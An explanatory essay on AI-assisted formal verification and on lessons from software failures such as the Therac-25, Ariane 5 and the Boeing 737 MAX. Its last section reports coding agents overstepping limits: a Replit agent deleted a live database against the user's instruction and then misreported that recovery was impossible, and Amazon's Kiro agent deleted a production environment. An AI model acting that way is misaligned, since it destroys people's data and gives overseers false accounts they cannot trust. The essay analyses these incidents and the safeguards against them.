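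In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agents on CLEVER. Each agent had to write a specification from an English description and then prove it equivalent to a human-written specification. Across its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a specification that it judged valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but it proved equivalence for only 67.

The gap arose mainly because many of the human specifications were wrong. The audit found errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. On the 80 problems with sound references, Claude proved equivalence for 65. Most of the remaining cases weren't clear mistakes, because the English description allowed more than one sensible reading. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for several readings of each of the 105 problems it hadn't yet matched, only 15 of its 290 candidates matched the reference.

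AI can therefore help people find errors in specifications, and the people it is compared with make mistakes too. The ambiguous descriptions are more worrying. Suppose a nurse asks that a pump never deliver more than 10 millilitres in an hour. One model might apply the limit to each hour on the clock, and another to any 60 minutes. The first reading would let the pump deliver 10 millilitres at 1:55 and another 10 at 2:05, and a proof would still confirm that it had obeyed the limit. Someone who knows what the drug does has to choose the reading.

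### Whether AI will make proof common

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argue that AI both reduces the work of formal proof and makes it necessary. Models can write proofs that used to take specialists months. Their tendency to make things up does little harm here, since the checker rejects a false proof and the model can try again. Proof becomes necessary because AI produces more code than people can read. If a machine has proved that the code meets its specification, people can read the much shorter specification instead.

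The benchmark results strongly support the claim about cost, at least for small programs. Short competition programs are much easier to prove than an operating system kernel such as seL4, so the costs aren't directly comparable. But a price of about a dollar changes which functions are worth proving.

The claim that people can read the specification instead of the code holds only if the specification is short and clear. The digit-reversal program takes about as many lines to specify as to write. For such functions, checking the specification may take as much work as checking the code, although reviewers gain a second, independent description to compare with the code. A rule such as "the pump never runs while its door is open" is better suited to this approach because it is one line long and can constrain thousands of lines of code.

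Legacy C code is a bigger obstacle. Most of the new results concern Lean, Dafny or Rust, and the Rust results depend partly on the language's design. Serbanuta and colleagues can translate Rust into Lean cleanly because Rust prevents two parts of a program from changing the same memory unexpectedly. C has no such rule, so proofs about C code must also account for pointers that might refer to the same memory. Even in Rust, they had to rewrite parts of 27 problems, one of them because their tools couldn't handle a floating-point square root. Many control programs use floating-point arithmetic.

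Old code also often lacks a specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) avoids this by treating existing code as the specification. Agents port C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and check each port against the original. For small functions, they write a faster version and prove it gives the same results as the old one. This is useful for speeding up code that people already trust, but the new version will reproduce any faults in the old one.

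A safety-critical project also has to justify its tools. A Lean proof about a translated Rust program applies to the original Rust only if the translation is correct. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 19,555 test cases on the Rust and Lean versions of 105 programs and found no differences, which is good evidence but not a proof. A company would have to justify the translation to its assessor, qualify the proof checker and use a compiler it can trust. Lean helps with qualifying the checker because anyone can recheck a finished proof, whereas a Verus result depends on its solver.

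Companies could adopt AI more easily through the proof tools they already use, such as SPARK and Frama-C. Ganguly and colleagues' system settled 597 of 600 proof conditions from existing industrial verification projects, so models may soon complete most of the proofs that today's automatic solvers can't. But Airbus's engineers already rarely have to help with a proof, and they would still have to write the contracts, so better proof automation alone would save them little work.

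## What failures and deployments reveal about where checking matters

Accident reports show which mistakes got past a project's checks and at what stage they arose. They can't show how often each kind of mistake occurs, because they cover only failures, and faults that reviewers catch rarely leave a public record. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), reviews dealt with "literally thousands of problems" during the development of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, but they missed the one that caused the failure.

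The table gives a rough judgement, made with hindsight, of whether each kind of check would have caught the main fault in four well-known cases.

| Case | Where the fault arose | Static typing | Code review | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, editing fault | Design and code | No | Possibly | Yes, by model checking |
| Therac-25, counter fault | Code | Yes, with the right type | Probably | Yes |
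| Ariane 5 | Reused requirement | No | Only with the new flight path | Only with the new flight path |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Requirement | No | No, but a review of the requirement could | Only with an extra safety rule |
| Airbus A320 | Software update | Unlikely | Unclear | Unlikely |

### Therac-25: two coding errors and a missing interlock

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' papers.

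The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment, and the software had to check that the turntable and the beam settings matched. Two different errors could make this check fail.

The first fault caused two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. After an operator typed in a treatment, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for corrections only at the start of that time. If the operator finished changing the type of treatment within those eight seconds, the screen showed the corrected values and one part of the program moved the turntable to match them, but another part kept the beam settings for the original entry.

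Testing could easily miss this fault. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until the hospital's physicist told him that he had to type fast. AECL had told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, its quality assurance manager explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

The second error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a variable called `Class3` to record whether it still had to check the turntable's position. Zero meant that no check was necessary. The program added one to the variable on every pass through a setup routine, instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable was a single byte, which can't hold more than 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button while the variable was at zero. The patient may have received 8,000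 to 10,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 86.

A type checker could have stopped the Yakima error, but the program was in assembly language, which has no types. If it had been written in Ada with `Class3` declared as a Boolean, the compiler would have rejected the code that added one to that variable. Types would not have prevented the Tyler error, because every value had the right type and only the timing was wrong. A model checker might have found an order of events that left the beam on with the turntable out of place.

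Review would have been less certain. After the accidents, AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous functions. For two of them, the consultant found no faulty path through the code but couldn't give much assurance that none existed, because the code was complex and time was short. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks, which block the beam whatever the software does.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same editing error as the Therac-25, but it also had interlocks, independent circuits that kept the beam off if the settings were wrong. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. A physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents and traced the blown fuses to the same error. The interlocks had protected patients from a fault nobody knew about, but they had also made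 it easy to dismiss the fault as a nuisance.

AECL had left most of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software to replace them. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

### Ariane 5: correct code in the wrong rocket

The first Ariane 5, which was uncrewed, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The fault was in the software of the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused that software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

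The software in Ariane 5's navigation unit converted a 64-bit floating-point number, related to the rocket's horizontal speed, into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and after about 37 seconds the number became too large. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

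The calculation served no purpose by then. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it continued into the flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late pause. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature.

Strong typing could not have prevented the loss, since the software was already written in Ada, a strongly typed language. The conversion was legal, and Ada's run-time check detected that the number didn't fit. The fatal mistake was in the specified response, which treated every error as a random hardware fault that a backup could handle. Types also gave no protection once the data left the program, as with the Mars Climate Orbiter's data file, so diagnostic output could be mistaken for flight data.

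The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal speed, this was true only on Ariane 4. The source code didn't record the reasoning, and the Inquiry Board found that the mass of project documents had in effect hidden it from outside reviewers.

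A formal proof would have required the engineers to state the variable's permitted range in a contract. If they had used Ariane 5's flight path, the proof would have failed. But the project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's specification, so the engineers might have used the old range and proved the code safe. The contract would still have helped, because it would have stayed with the code, where a reviewer could question the range.

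The Board concluded that a test that fed the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. The project did simulate complete flights, but with software in place of the real unit. It had planned to include the real one but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because it considered the unit already qualified.

### Boeing 737 MAX: software that followed a dangerous requirement

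The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents up to then had come from faulty requirements, such as omissions or conditions nobody had planned for. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also fit this pattern of faulty requirements. Two planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

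Boeing had added a function called MCAS to the flight control software. If the aircraft's nose rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The review that the FAA (2020) published before letting the aircraft fly again identifies three dangerous features of the original design, all of which Boeing changed:

| Original design | Danger | Change |
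|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor of the nose's angle to the airflow | One bad sensor could trigger it | It compares two sensors |
| It could act again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | It repeatedly undid the pilot's corrections | It acts once each time the angle gets too high |
| Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was | Repeated commands could overpower the pilot | It stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft |

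In the second crash, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS four times, and the crew eventually could no longer counter it, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

A reviewer checking the MCAS code against its requirement would have had no reason to object to any of these features, and a prover would have confirmed that the code met the requirement. The proof would have failed only if somebody had added a rule that no single failed sensor may move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter. Engineers who had thought of that rule would probably have changed the design without a proof.

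People could have caught the problem by reviewing the requirement and its effect on the whole aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) why that didn't happen. Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and then extended it to low speeds, but didn't update some of the certification documents. Descriptions of the function were scattered across several files. Boeing also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots would react, without formally checking that they still held.

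Too few people were in a position to check the design. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of aircraft. The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A formally independent review gives little protection if the reviewers are too few or don't receive the information they need.

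The display software on the 737 MAX did not work as its designers intended. An alert that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard on every aircraft, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. Testing that requirement on an aircraft without the option would have revealed the mistake.

The FAA then spent more than 60,000 hours checking Boeing's changes. With Boeing, it also found an extremely unlikely computer failure, unrelated to the faulty sensor, that would have required the pilots to respond quickly. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops wrong stabiliser commands. The FAA and Boeing found this danger by analysing the whole system again after the accidents, but they could have done that analysis before the accidents.

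The Therac-25, Ariane 5 and 737 MAX all reused software or assumptions that had worked well elsewhere. Leveson and Turner warn that safety belongs to the system in which software is used and "is not a quality of the software itself". A coding agent that copies a routine from another project creates the same risk, and it may have no access to the original programmer's assumptions. A routine's long record of safe use is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe in a new product, unless the product uses it under the same conditions.

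### Airbus A320 and Toyota: faults in the computer's memory

Programs can also fail when the hardware corrupts their data. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark descended for several seconds without a command from the crew before the autopilot corrected it, as Scramble reported in *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). After analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

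EASA issued an emergency order on 28 November. Airlines had to make sure that the computers controlling certain wing and tail surfaces were safe before flying again, and operators of about 6,000 aircraft spent the weekend changing software, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). EASA attributes the weakness to a software update. AeroMorning identifies the update as version L104 on one type of computer and reports that earlier versions on that computer were not affected.

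Software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation, which can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one contributor to a system safety mailing list suggests that a condition in the new software could in theory be more exposed to such flips than the older code. For example, a program that rereads a value many times a second soon recovers from a flipped bit, but one that stores the value and relies on it for longer may not. This is only a possible explanation of what happened on the A320.

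Neither type checking nor a proof about source code can detect a bit that flips in flight. Engineers can test whether a program is vulnerable to such errors by deliberately corrupting its data while it runs. This method is called fault injection, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it for the most critical car software. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after an update, even if the old version had flown safely for years.

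The dispute over Toyota centres on a similar question about memory. After drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, the US road safety agency NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle. NASA's team included software and hardware specialists, who also looked at electromagnetic interference, according to NASA Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* (2011). The team's lead engineer said in a statement published by the U.S. Department of Transportation that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. The two agencies did identify sticking and trapped pedals as mechanical causes.

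In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a different account in a case over a fatal Camry crash. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code. He testified that a single flipped bit could stop a task that controlled the throttle and several of the car's safeguards. Toyota denied that its software was to blame. The jury found against the company and awarded $3 million in damages. The parties settled before the jury decided on any further penalty.

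The two accounts can be reconciled. NASA looked for evidence that electronics had caused real incidents and found none. Barr described a way the software could fail, and the jury had to decide whether that was the more likely explanation of one crash. Neither the investigation nor the verdict can settle what caused the incidents, because a flipped bit may leave no trace after the car restarts.

Carmakers can reduce the danger without settling the dispute. A brake override cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake, even if the accelerator is down. After the investigation, NHTSA considered making it compulsory. An override helps with a trapped pedal, and it would also help with a software fault, but only if it doesn't depend on the task that has failed. If Barr was right, Toyota had made too many of its safeguards depend on a single task.

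### AI agents with access to live systems

The best-known failures of coding agents come from ordinary software, and they have more to do with what the agent could access than with the code it wrote. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. In response, Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

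In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a similar failure at Amazon. Engineers had let the company's agent Kiro make changes to a cloud service in December, and the agent deleted and recreated the environment the service ran in, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed user error rather than AI, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. But it began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

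Amazon has a point, since a person or a simple script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But permissions that are safe for a careful engineer may be too broad for an agent that acts quickly and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Type checking or proof would have made little difference in either case, because a command to delete a database can be valid. The useful safeguards, such as a separate copy of the data or a person who must approve the command, were outside the agent and do much the same job as the Therac-20's interlocks.

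NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied such safeguards in December 2025, when it had Claude plan drives of 210 and 246 metres for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude used images taken from orbit to choose a route around hazards and wrote the driving commands. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, and made small changes.

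This arrangement suits AI because engineers check the plan before the rover moves, and the simulation doesn't depend on Claude's own judgement. Two successful drives can't show how often the plans would be wrong, though, and nobody's life depended on them. Commands for two particular drives are also much easier to simulate than a brake controller that has to work in every situation for fifteen years.

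Outsiders can't easily tell whether any certified aircraft, car or medical device already contains AI-written code, because the safety standards don't require manufacturers to publish who or what wrote each line. Even AUMOVIO's account of its own pilot doesn't settle the question. If such code contributes to an accident, investigators will be able to establish its origin only if the manufacturer kept a record.
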